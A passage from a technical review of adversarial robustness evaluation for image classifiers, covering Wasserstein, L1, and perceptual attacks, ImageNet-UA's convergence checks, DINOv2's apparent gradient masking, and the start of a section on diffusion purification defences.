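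Their own attacks optimize the transport plan instead of the image, which is the sum of the mass arriving at each pixel. After a gradient step has produced a matrix $G$, exact projection must find the nearest plan that starts from the original image and stays within the cost limit. Only the cost limit connects the rows of the plan. Wu and colleagues therefore put a price λ on transport and solved each row separately:

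$$\Pi(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\Pi \ge 0,\; \Pi \mathbf{1} = x} \lVert \Pi - G + \lambda C \rVert^2$$

If the resulting transport plan exceeds the distance limit, the algorithm, called dual projection, raises the penalty on transport. Otherwise, it lowers the penalty. Each round halves the range of possible penalties, and 15 rounds were usually enough.

They also used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which avoids projection altogether. At each step, it finds the allowed plan $\hat{\Pi}_t$ that is best according to a linear approximation of the loss, and moves part of the way towards it:

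$$\Pi_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,\Pi_t + \eta_t\,\hat{\Pi}_t, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1}$$

The allowed plans form a convex set, so an average of two allowed plans is also allowed. Wu and colleagues kept a small entropy term when solving the linear problem, because without it a tiny numerical error could produce a completely different plan, or one that exceeds the budget.

The table shows the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 network under each attack.

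| Attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original setting | 93.0% | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, tuned | 89.9% | 65.6% |
| PGD with dual projection | 30.3% | 3.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5% | 3.7% |

At the larger budget, the original attack overestimated robustness by at least 82 percentage points, and tuning its entropy term reduced that error by only 20 points. Dual projection lowered accuracy about as much at a budget of 0.005 as Wong and colleagues had reported at 0.1, which is 20 times larger.

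This casts doubt on the 61% and 76% that they reported for the two defended networks at 0.1. Training on the weaker attack also produced less robust networks. A CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues trained on projected Sinkhorn kept only 41.2% accuracy against all three attacks at 0.005. Training on Frank-Wolfe instead raised this to 56.8%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.5, the same change raised accuracy from 0.6% to 59.7%.

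The approximation had also misled researchers about what the attacks look like. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in each picture, and took this to be a property of Wasserstein attacks. Wu and colleagues found that accurate attacks usually move just a few pixels, and that perturbations follow the shapes only when the entropy term is large.

Even 3.4% is only an upper bound, since Wu and colleagues kept the 5 × 5 limit on movement. For defended networks, a certificate would help show how far below such a bound the true figure could be, but Wong and colleagues explain that the usual methods fail because they track the range of values each pixel can take. A small Wasserstein budget is enough to move all the mass out of any one pixel, or to fill it from its neighbours, so each pixel's range includes every possible value and the resulting certificate is useless.

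### L1 changes and the pixel range

Projecting onto an L1 ball is a solved problem, but L1 attacks are harder because they must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that earlier L1 versions of PGD handled these two limits badly, both when choosing a step and when projecting.

Under an L1 budget alone, the best step according to the gradient changes only the value with the largest gradient. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, so this step would change one value by 12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attack also respects the pixel range, the best step moves the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the next largest, until the budget is used up. If pixel values are evenly spread, each can move by about 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 allows changes to about 24 of the image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack,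 SLIDE, instead changes a fixed share of the values at each step, 1% by default. Croce and Hein found that the best share differed between classifiers.

Earlier attacks also projected in two stages, first onto the L1 ball and then into the pixel range by clipping. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and a gradient step raises both values by 0.5.

| Stage | First pixel | Second pixel | Budget used |
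|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L1 projection | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| L1 projection, then clipping | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Exact projection onto both limits | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Clipping discards the part of the budget that went to the first pixel, while exact projection gives it to the second. Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never ends further from the original image than exact projection, and ends strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. Exact projection takes about as long as the two-stage method.

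They built both corrections into L1-APGD, a version of their earlier APGD attack. It starts by changing 20% of the values at each step, then adjusts this share according to how many values differ from the original in the best image so far. A stronger variant runs the first 30% of its iterations with three times the real budget and the next 30% with twice the budget. After each of these stages, it projects the result onto the next, smaller set, which gives the final search a good starting point. Even the simpler version with 25 steps beat the older PGD attacks with 100 steps on the two networks in their comparison.

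Kang and colleagues had already avoided L1 projection in 2019 by using Frank-Wolfe for the L1 attack in ImageNet-UA. They called this more principled than the heuristics used in earlier attacks. But an attack without projection can still optimize poorly, and Croce and Hein did not include this one in their comparison.

They re-measured five published CIFAR-10 defences on 1,000 test images, using an L1 version of AutoAttack with a budget of 12. Kim and colleagues, and Xu and Yang, had designed their defences for L∞ attacks, so L1 was a held-out attack for them. Madaan and colleagues had trained one network on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together, and Maini and colleagues had trained two, one on the average loss and one with MSD.

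| Defence | L1 in training | Originally reported | SLIDE, 10 restarts | L1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | 81.18% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | No | 59.63% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Madaan and colleagues | Yes | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, average | Yes | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | Yes | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |

The held-out scores fell by 66 and 52 points, while the others fell by 3 to 7. Croce and Hein retrained Kim and colleagues' network because the original was unavailable, so part of the drop in its score may come from differences between the two networks. But the retrained network's clean accuracy was 81.9%, less than a point above the robust accuracy originally reported, which suggests that the original attack had almost no effect.

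With ten restarts, SLIDE had already removed most of the overestimate using the old two-stage method, so exact projection is not the main reason for the two large drops in the table. Croce and Hein's ensemble lowered the five scores by a further 3 to 6 points.

Exact projection also does not help when the classifier's gradients are masked. On one L∞ defence with severe gradient masking, accuracy was 41.4% after a short run of L1-APGD, but 20.2% under an L1 version of the gradient-free Square Attack.

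Training on L1 attacks had been difficult as well. Maini and colleagues found that a network trained only on L1 PGD had less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein suspect that standard L1 PGD always changes about the same number of pixels, so training never covers the rest of the perturbation set. Their network, trained on ten steps of L1-APGD, kept 60.3% accuracy under L1 AutoAttack. Five other attacks together lowered this to 59.7%, perhaps because the network had slightly overfitted to L1-APGD.

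### Perceptual distance and PAT

Neither L1 nor Wasserstein distance closely matches what people notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited attacks with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by their effects inside a neural network. Each layer of the network gives a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides a layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is then

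$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

In a study with about 14,000 human judgements, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the changes made by different attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used AlexNet to set the limit in their evaluations. If they had used the classifier under test instead, each classifier would have had a different perturbation set.

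The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has an irregular, non-convex shape that depends on the network's weights, and there is no formula for projecting onto it. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks. The first, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), approximates $\phi$ near the current image by its matrix of derivatives, $J$, and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; (\nabla L)^{\top}\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert J\delta \rVert_2 \le \eta$$

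The solution points along $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla L$, so the attack moves further in directions that barely affect LPIPS. It estimates this direction with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, takes an approximate step, and then projects approximately.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximizes

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

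LPA applies no penalty inside the budget. If a run ends outside the budget, LPA multiplies λ by 10 and runs again, trying up to five values of λ. If the final image is still outside the budget, LPA projects it back. The next table compares the two attacks on networks trained in different ways.

| Dataset and training | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, manifold regularization | 8.7% | 9.1% |
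| CIFAR-10, PAT with its own LPIPS | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet LPIPS | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100, PAT with its own LPIPS | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100, PAT with AlexNet LPIPS | 31.1% | 1.6% |

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) is Laidlaw and colleagues' own defence. On CIFAR-10, under PPGD, the version of PAT that computes LPIPS with the network being trained looks better than manifold regularization, a defence without adversarial training. Under LPA, it looks much worse. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PPGD overestimates the robustness of both PAT networks by more than 26 points.

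PAT trains a classifier on a faster attack called Fast-LPA, which runs once while λ rises from 1 to 10 and skips the final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT against L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which it had used in training. The better PAT network classified 32.5% of ImageNet-100 images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

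It is debatable whether these attacks were unseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, object that the LPIPS perturbation set contains a large portion of the sets used in the test. They count an attack as unforeseen only if its perturbation set contains all the perturbations allowed in training, plus others. By that definition, PAT's result mostly shows that training on a broad set protects against narrower ones. Laidlaw and colleagues' data support this reading, because LPA also broke nearly all the images that L2 or warping attacks broke.

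Dai and colleagues added a penalty to PAT that keeps the network's internal features from varying much across the perturbation set. They report a 21% improvement over PAT on LPIPS-based attacks. Given the gap between PPGD and LPA, the size of such an improvement could depend heavily on which attack is used to measure it.

### A general constrained solver

A general-purpose solver can handle the whole problem without a projection designed for each distance. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used PyGRANSO, which accepts almost any constraint that has a derivative nearly everywhere. PyGRANSO estimates the curvature of the loss and the constraints, sets its step sizes automatically and stops when it meets preset tolerances for progress and constraint violation.

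PyGRANSO was too slow without changes. An L∞ budget and the pixel range each create thousands of separate limits, so Liang and colleagues "folded" many limits $c_i(x') \le 0$ into one:

$$\Big\lVert \big(\max\{c_1(x'),0\},\, \ldots,\, \max\{c_m(x'),0\}\big) \Big\rVert_2 \le 0$$

This holds exactly when every original limit holds. They also capped the margin loss at 0.01, because any positive margin already means the attack has succeeded. Without a cap, the solver could keep raising the loss instead of bringing the perturbation back within the budget.

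They compared this method, PWCF, with Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks on a PAT network for ImageNet-100, using an LPIPS budget of 0.5. An attack succeeded only if its final image fooled the network and stayed within the constraints. The table gives results for two loss functions.

| Attack | Success, cross-entropy | Violations, cross-entropy | Success, margin | Violations, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
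| Fast-LPA | 3.54% | 73.8% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| PPGD | 25.5% | 5.44% | 38.5% | 0% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| PWCF | 93.6% | 0.62% | 100% | 0% |

With the margin loss, PWCF found an allowed adversarial version of every image, so the worst-case robust accuracy on this test is zero. LPA failed on 3% of the images and PPGD on 61.5%. PPGD may have had poor settings here, since in Laidlaw and colleagues' evaluation of what appears to be the same network, it succeeded on about 59% of the correctly classified images. LPA succeeded on about 98% in that evaluation, close to the 97% that Liang and colleagues found. The choice of loss affected every attack's success rate, and even PWCF's fell by more than 6 points with a different loss.

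A general solver can be weaker than a specialized attack. On an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 72.8% under PWCF with its better loss and 68.0% under APGD. Counting an image as broken if either method succeeded lowered accuracy to 67.1%. For the PAT network under L∞ attacks, combining the methods this way lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 45.2%. The two methods evidently fail on different images, so PWCF is useful as a second check even where a good projection exists.

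Liang and colleagues overstate PGD's limits when they say it can't handle distances other than L1, L2 and L∞. Two years earlier, dual projection had given PGD an exact Wasserstein projection. But that projection required separate mathematics, and nobody has found an equivalent for LPIPS.

### When an attack exceeds its budget

An attack that exceeds its budget can break images that are robust within that budget, so the accuracy measured under it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are robust. An attack breaks 400 of the other 500 within the budget, and 100 of the robust ones by exceeding it. The measured accuracy is 50%, which is correct only because the 100 vulnerable images the attack missed offset the 100 robust images it broke.

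Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with the pixel range. Their fast attacks often produced pixel values above 1. Clipping those values would have removed mass, and the Wasserstein distance is undefined between images with different total mass, so they wrote a slower algorithm that repairs the final image to satisfy both the pixel range and the Wasserstein budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, accuracy under dual projection was 42.6% before the repair and 63.4% after it. Accuracy under the strongest valid attack can't exceed 63.4%, but it could be above or below 42.6%. They had no efficient repair for projected Sinkhorn, so they ran it without enforcing the pixel range, and accuracy was still 96.5%.

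Laidlaw and colleagues ruled out Fast-LPA for evaluation because it can exceed its budget. Liang and colleagues found that 73.8% of its final images broke the constraints when it used cross-entropy. An evaluator who accepted these images could have reported an accuracy as low as 22.7% without knowing whether the attacks met the constraints. Rejecting them gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but a very loose one, because Fast-LPA would leave 96.5% accuracy on images that PWCF could attack successfully every time.

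## ImageNet-UA: what the convergence checks of an attack suite showed (2019 to 2023)

Most held-out attacks come from separate papers, each with its own optimizer and settings. ImageNet-UA optimizes all its attacks with PGD and averages the results into a single score, so a fault in the optimizer could affect every attack in the average. The suite's developers ran several checks for such faults, but some were much less able to detect them than others.

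Two versions of the suite appeared under the title *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Kang and colleagues wrote the first in 2019. Kaufmann and colleagues replaced it in 2023 with a larger set of attacks and a different score.

### The 2019 suite and its score

When OpenAI announced the work in August 2019, it suggested four attacks as a starting point: L1, Elastic, Fog and JPEG with an L2 limit. A later revision of the paper settled on six: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Fog optimizes the parameters of an algorithm that normally draws random fog. Gabor adds striped noise to the image and optimizes properties such as the stripes' direction. Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, using these six attacks and the L∞ and L2 attacks.

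Their score for a single attack, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares a network with others that trained on that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the network's measured accuracy under attack $A$ at one of six budgets. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy at that budget among networks trained on the same attack. A UAR near 100 means that the network is about as accurate under an unfamiliar attack as a network trained on it. The suite's main score was the mean UAR over the six attacks.

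Testing at six budgets helps avoid judging a network by small budgets alone, where an L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic well even though larger budgets showed that it did not. A weak attack can still distort UAR in either direction, because UAR divides the network's summed accuracies by the summed ATA values. The published ATA values for Elastic add up to 402.3, so a network that averages 40% accuracy over the six budgets has a UAR of 100 × 240/402.3, or 59.7. If the attack overestimates this network's accuracy by 10 points at each budget and the ATA values are right, the correct UAR is 44.7. If each ATA value is 10 points too high and the network's accuracies are right, the correct UAR is 70.1.

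The numerator and denominator of the score can also come from different attack settings. Kang, Sun and colleagues published the ATA values with their code, so users can score a new network without adversarial training. The code's example command runs an L∞ attack for 100 steps, but the paper's tests used 200. If the shorter attack is weaker, the user's score rises, because the numerator increases while the published ATA values in the denominator stay the same.

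### Fifty steps compared with two hundred

During training, Kang and colleagues ran each attack for 10 steps, except for Elastic, which they ran for 30 because it is harder to optimize. During testing, they ran every attack for 200 steps towards one random wrong class. For the Lp, JPEG and Elastic attacks, they set the step size to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

They then repeated the ImageNet-100 tests with 50 steps, for all the attacks and adversarially trained networks, and found only minor deviations. With their formula, the longer run can travel twice as far in steps half as long, so it also searches more finely. The small deviations are therefore good evidence that the original searches had not stopped too early.

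The convergence check compares each attack only with a longer run of the same attack, so both runs share any weakness other than too few steps. If the search gets stuck at a low local maximum of the loss or where the gradient is zero, accuracy will be the same after 50 steps or 5,000.

A network can obstruct its gradient without rounding numbers or using randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable networks that resist both PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, and attributes their resistance to gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks can still break such networks.

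Choosing the target class at random is another weakness, and even quadrupling the number of steps can't fix it because the target stays the same. Suppose the budget is large enough to push a certain ImageNet-100 image into 10 of its 99 wrong classes. An attack with one random target aims at one of those 10 about 10% of the time. Otherwise it aims at a class it can't reach, and it succeeds only if it happens to cross into another wrong class on the way.

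Some of the published ATA values are hard to interpret for this reason. Quadrupling the JPEG budget from 0.5 to 2 lowers ATA from 72.8% to 1.1%, but quadrupling the Fog budget from 2,048 to 8,192 lowers it only from 68.4% to 64.7%. Training on fog may have made the networks robust to it, or the search may have failed to find the stronger attacks that the larger budget allows. Comparing results at 50 and 200 steps can't distinguish between these explanations.

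### The 2023 suite and its search settings

Kaufmann and colleagues wrote nineteen attacks and chose eight for their main score, UA2. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remained from the earlier suite, and four others joined them:

- **Wood** overlays a pattern of concentric rings and optimizes the coordinates that generate it.
- **Glitch** turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar.
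- **Kaleidoscope** overlays coloured polygons and optimizes their colours and the brightness of their borders.
- **Pixel** divides the image into blocks and optimizes how strongly each block blurs into a single colour.

Unlike UAR, UA2 is a plain average of accuracies, so weak optimization can only raise it. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget, and the main score uses the medium one. Human raters correctly labelled 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals, so most attacked images were still recognizable. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that the benchmark uses only eight of its attacks to save computation. Using more attacks would test more kinds of change, but it would not correct a fault in the optimizer they all share.

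The 2023 attacks push the model away from the correct label instead of toward a random wrong class, which removes one weakness of the earlier tests. Kaufmann and colleagues also swept step sizes extensively to find the most effective one for each attack. On ImageNet, they ran each of the eight core attacks for 80 to 100 steps. The table compares the total distance each search can travel with the full width of its medium budget, assuming every step has the published length.

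| Attack | Norm | Steps | Step size | Medium budget | Distance ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | L2 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| JPEG | L∞ | 80 | 0.0024 | 3/255 | 8.2 |
| Glitch | L∞ | 90 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Wood | L∞ | 80 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | L∞ | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 90 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Elastic | L2 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Snow | L2 | 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.3 |

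Six of the searches can cross the range more than twice, but Elastic and Snow can't cross it once. A Snow search can move at most 10 units, less than its budget of 15, so it can't reach the edge of the perturbation set if it starts in the middle. Its steps stay the same at the high budget of 25. The 40-step attack on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had a similar limit, and extending it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

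This may matter little in practice. The worst snowfall may lie close to the starting point, and the sweeps presumably found that longer steps did no better at this number of steps. The obvious check would be to run many more steps of the same short length. Kaufmann and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of optimization, but they averaged over all eight attacks and all their networks, which could easily hide an attack that was still improving.

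### How much the search contributes

Kaufmann and colleagues also scored several ImageNet networks on the same eight attacks with their random starting parameters left unoptimized. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup alter training images without using adversarial attacks.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Unoptimized attacks | Optimized attacks (UA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
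| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 attacks, ε = 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ attacks, ε = 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network scores 12 points above the L2-trained one before the attacks are optimized and 12.3 points below it afterwards. Optimization moves all four networks without adversarial training from above the two adversarially trained networks to below them.

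Clean accuracy explains much of the order in the first column. The ordinary network classifies 76.1% of unaltered images correctly, and the L2-trained network 56.1%. Random changes remove about a quarter of each network's correct answers, so the ordinary network stays ahead. Optimization then removes nearly all of the ordinary network's remaining correct answers and about two thirds of the L2-trained network's.

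A partly optimized attack would give scores in between, and could rank the networks in either order. If both scores fell in proportion as the search progressed, they would cross about halfway. A researcher who stopped just before that point would conclude that L2 training reduces robustness to unseen attacks, even though the attack had already lowered the ordinary network's score by more than 25 points.

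Attacks also differ in how much they depend on optimization. In a separate test on 1,000 images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 75.2%. Random, unoptimized versions of JPEG, Pixel and Snow left its accuracy at 74% to 75%, so almost all the harm from these attacks comes from optimization. If the optimization fails on an image, the network will usually classify that image correctly. A random, unoptimized Kaleidoscope overlay reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

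### Gradient search compared with random search

Gradient search was a much stronger attack than random search when Kaufmann and colleagues compared them. Their randomized grid search ran the classifier 1,000 times per image and left UA2 at 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for gradient search. They don't name the network they attacked. In the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, ten random rotations lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did.

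The number of parameters probably explains why the result is so different from the one for rotations. In an attack with $d$ parameters, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the best of 1,000 random directions reaches about $3.2/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 parameters, the best cosine is about 0.03, so a small move in that direction raises the loss by only about 3% as much as an equal move along the gradient. A rotation and shift has only three parameters, so 1,000 random draws would cover the space densely.

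Gradient search outperformed random search while using less than a third of the computation. A gradient step takes roughly as much computation as three runs of the classifier, so 100 steps take about as much as 300 runs.

The result is strong evidence that the gradient is informative for this network, and the gradient search's score is at most 7.2 points too high. But random search is a very weak baseline in thousands of dimensions. On another network, an attack could outperform it by a wide margin and still miss many harmful changes.

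### Why stable averages are weak evidence

The 2023 attacks start from random parameters, so their results depend on the random seed. Kaufmann and colleagues computed UA2 with five seeds for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an L2-trained one. The standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points, respectively, which they considered minor.

That makes a published UA2 score easy to reproduce, but an attack can reproduce the same wrong average every time. In the restart example from the start of this report, 70% of the images are vulnerable and each run breaks each of them with probability 0.2. The measured accuracy after one run is 86%, which is 56 points too high. If the outcomes for different images are independent, the standard deviation of that figure over $n$ images is

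$$\frac{\sqrt{0.7\,n \times 0.2 \times 0.8}}{n}$$

For 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, this standard deviation is 0.15 percentage points, so five seeds would each give almost exactly 86%. The standard deviation for one attack on that many independent images cannot exceed 0.22 points, however bad the attack is, because each image contributes a variance of at most one quarter.

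The five runs would be far more informative if the researcher counted an image as broken whenever any run succeeded. In the example, this would lower the score from 86% to 52.9% with no further computation. Averaging the runs leaves the score too high because a different set of vulnerable images survives each time.

The choice of networks also limited how large an overestimate the seed check could detect. ResNet-50's UA2 of 1.6% can be at most 1.6 points too high, while the L2-trained network's 13.9% could be too high by as much as 13.9 points. Neither result is much evidence about networks that score above 20%, where a weak attack could inflate the score by more.

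Another pair of results in the 2023 paper is harder to reconcile. In the earlier test on 1,000 images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 13.2% accuracy under the optimized attacks, compared with 1.6% in the main results. Its accuracy was 30.4% instead of 0.9% under Gabor, and 30.8% instead of 6.3% under Wood. The small sample can't account for these differences, and the paper doesn't explain them. A smaller budget in the 1,000-image test could, but the unoptimized scores from the two tests are close, at 56.4% and 55.2%. This suggests similar budgets, although random versions of some attacks may depend little on the budget. If the budgets were the same, the search in the smaller test overestimated this network's robustness by at least 11 points.

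That smaller test had a different purpose, to see whether adversarial images made for one network also fool others. For every attack and pair of networks, these transferred images fooled a network less often than images made for that network. This is reassuring, because a direct attack that did worse than a transferred one would almost certainly be faulty. The test covered four networks, but not the one with the highest score on the benchmark.

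### DINOv2 under a stronger L∞ attack

That network was the large version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. It had a clean accuracy of 86.1% and a UA2 of 27.7%. The next highest UA2 in the main results was 25.8%, for a vision transformer trained on L∞ attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues took DINOv2's result as a sign that large-scale self-supervised training improves robustness to unseen attacks.

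DINOv2 also kept 15.3% accuracy under the L∞ attack (50 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255), while nearly all the other networks in the main results that had no adversarial training scored 0.0%. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) gave little reason to expect this, since it had found no significant difference in robustness between the previous generation of these networks and transformers trained with labels.

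Kaufmann and colleagues therefore attacked DINOv2 again, this time with APGD, Croce and Hein's attack that sets its own step size. They call the stronger test AutoAttack but report results only for its two APGD attacks, one with cross-entropy and one with target classes. They compare DINOv2 with a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks.

| Network | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
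| L∞-trained ResNet-50 | PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 46.2% | 37.9% | 22.6% |
| | Both APGD attacks | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | PGD | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| | Both APGD attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PGD overestimated DINOv2's robustness by its entire score at every budget. For once, the size of the error is known almost exactly.

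The PGD results already gave reason to suspect that the attack on DINOv2 was weak. Quadrupling the budget lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 22.9 points but DINOv2's by only 2.3. Even a network that resists small changes should fail on many more images under a much larger budget. DINOv2's nearly constant score suggests that the search was stuck on a fixed group of images, since a larger budget does not help when the search has no useful direction to follow.

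On ImageNet-100, PGD even put the two networks in the wrong order. With a budget of 8/255, DINOv2 scored 37.7% and the L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 15.7%. Under both APGD attacks, DINOv2 scored 0.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 13.6%.

On ImageNet-100, better step sizes were not enough to fully break DINOv2. APGD with cross-entropy still left it with 17.3% accuracy at 4/255, and the targeted attack, which uses a different loss, broke all the remaining images. The cross-entropy gradient may have vanished because DINOv2 was highly confident, though Kaufmann and colleagues did not test this. They required defences to let an attacker compute gradients, but a network can meet this requirement and still produce gradients too small or misleading to use.

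### Is DINOv2's UA2 score too high?

The stronger attacks were all L∞ attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues did not rerun JPEG, Snow or any other core attack on DINOv2 with a better optimizer, so we can only infer that DINOv2's UA2 is inflated. There is good reason to infer this, because all eight attacks use PGD and depend on the classifier's own gradient. If that gradient is zero around an image, every attack that starts near the image gets a zero gradient too.

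The JPEG result fits this explanation. DINOv2 scored 14.3% under JPEG, close to its 15.3% under L∞ PGD. The other networks without adversarial training scored at most 0.2% under JPEG and at most 0.5% under PGD. Like PGD, JPEG makes small changes across the whole image. Random changes of this kind do almost no harm, so the attack depends entirely on its search. Most likely, both attacks got stuck on many of the same images. Comparing the images that DINOv2 still classified correctly under each attack would settle this.

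The case is weaker for the other attacks. Kaleidoscope and Wood alter the image substantially before the search begins, which may make the network less confident and restore a useful gradient. DINOv2's 46.2% under Kaleidoscope is far above the 24.3% of the largest ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, but that could reflect real robustness to overlaid shapes. Under Glitch and Pixel, DINOv2's scores are similar to those of ConvNeXt-V2 networks, whose accuracy PGD reduced to 0.0%.

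If DINOv2's true accuracy under JPEG is zero and its other seven scores are right, its UA2 falls from 27.7% to 25.9%, about the same as the 25.8% of the L∞-trained transformer. If PGD overestimated each of the eight scores by 15.3 points, or by the entire score where it was below 15.3%, DINOv2's UA2 would be 12.7%, below the 13.9% of the L2-trained ResNet-50. The second case is only an illustration, because nobody knows how the L∞ error carries over to the other attacks.

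The large ConvNeXt-V2 also supports the broader claim that progress in computer vision has improved robustness to unseen attacks. It scored 19.2%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. PGD and JPEG both reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, so it shows no sign of gradient masking similar to DINOv2's. However, most of its UA2 comes from Elastic, Wood and Gabor, and a working L∞ attack doesn't show that those three attacks found the worst case.

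Kaufmann and colleagues suggested that future work use AutoAttack for comparison instead of basic PGD. This would make the L∞ figure reported beside UA2 more reliable but leave UA2 unchanged, because the eight core attacks would still use PGD with fixed steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured.

### Stronger tests for Lp attacks than for the rest

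Later users of the suite have kept this imbalance. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied networks that learn to resist new attacks one after another. For their main results, they used the full AutoAttack against L2 and L∞ changes, but ran stAdv and a recolouring attack for 20 steps. They ran the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks with default settings, which on CIFAR-10 allow only 20 steps for Snow and 30 for Elastic.

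They added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the logits for an attacked image close to those for the original. The table shows the penalty's effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained only on L2 attacks, with the other three attacks held out.

| Test attack | Optimizer | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | AutoAttack | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| L∞ | AutoAttack | 28.4% | 34.0% |
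| Recolouring | 20 steps | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| stAdv | 20 steps | 2.1% | 48.2% |

The gain of 5.6 points against L∞ attacks persisted under AutoAttack and is probably real. The gains of 20.5 and 46.2 points were measured with much weaker attacks. The penalty may help more against changes of colour and shape than against small pixel changes. But it closely resembles logit pairing, which also made networks look robust until Engstrom and colleagues ran the attack for more than its default 20 steps. Running stAdv for several hundred steps with restarts, on the networks with and without the penalty, would show how much of the 46-point gain is real.

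## Purification defences and their claims about unseen attacks (2022 to 2026)

Purification defences train on no attacks, so every attack is held out. A generative model trained only on ordinary images cleans each input, and an unmodified classifier labels the result. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, worked this way. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, and their robustness scores have again depended on how well the attacker could compute a gradient.

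### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a defence called DiffPure from such a model. It handles an attacked image $x_a$ in three stages:

1. It mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:
$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$
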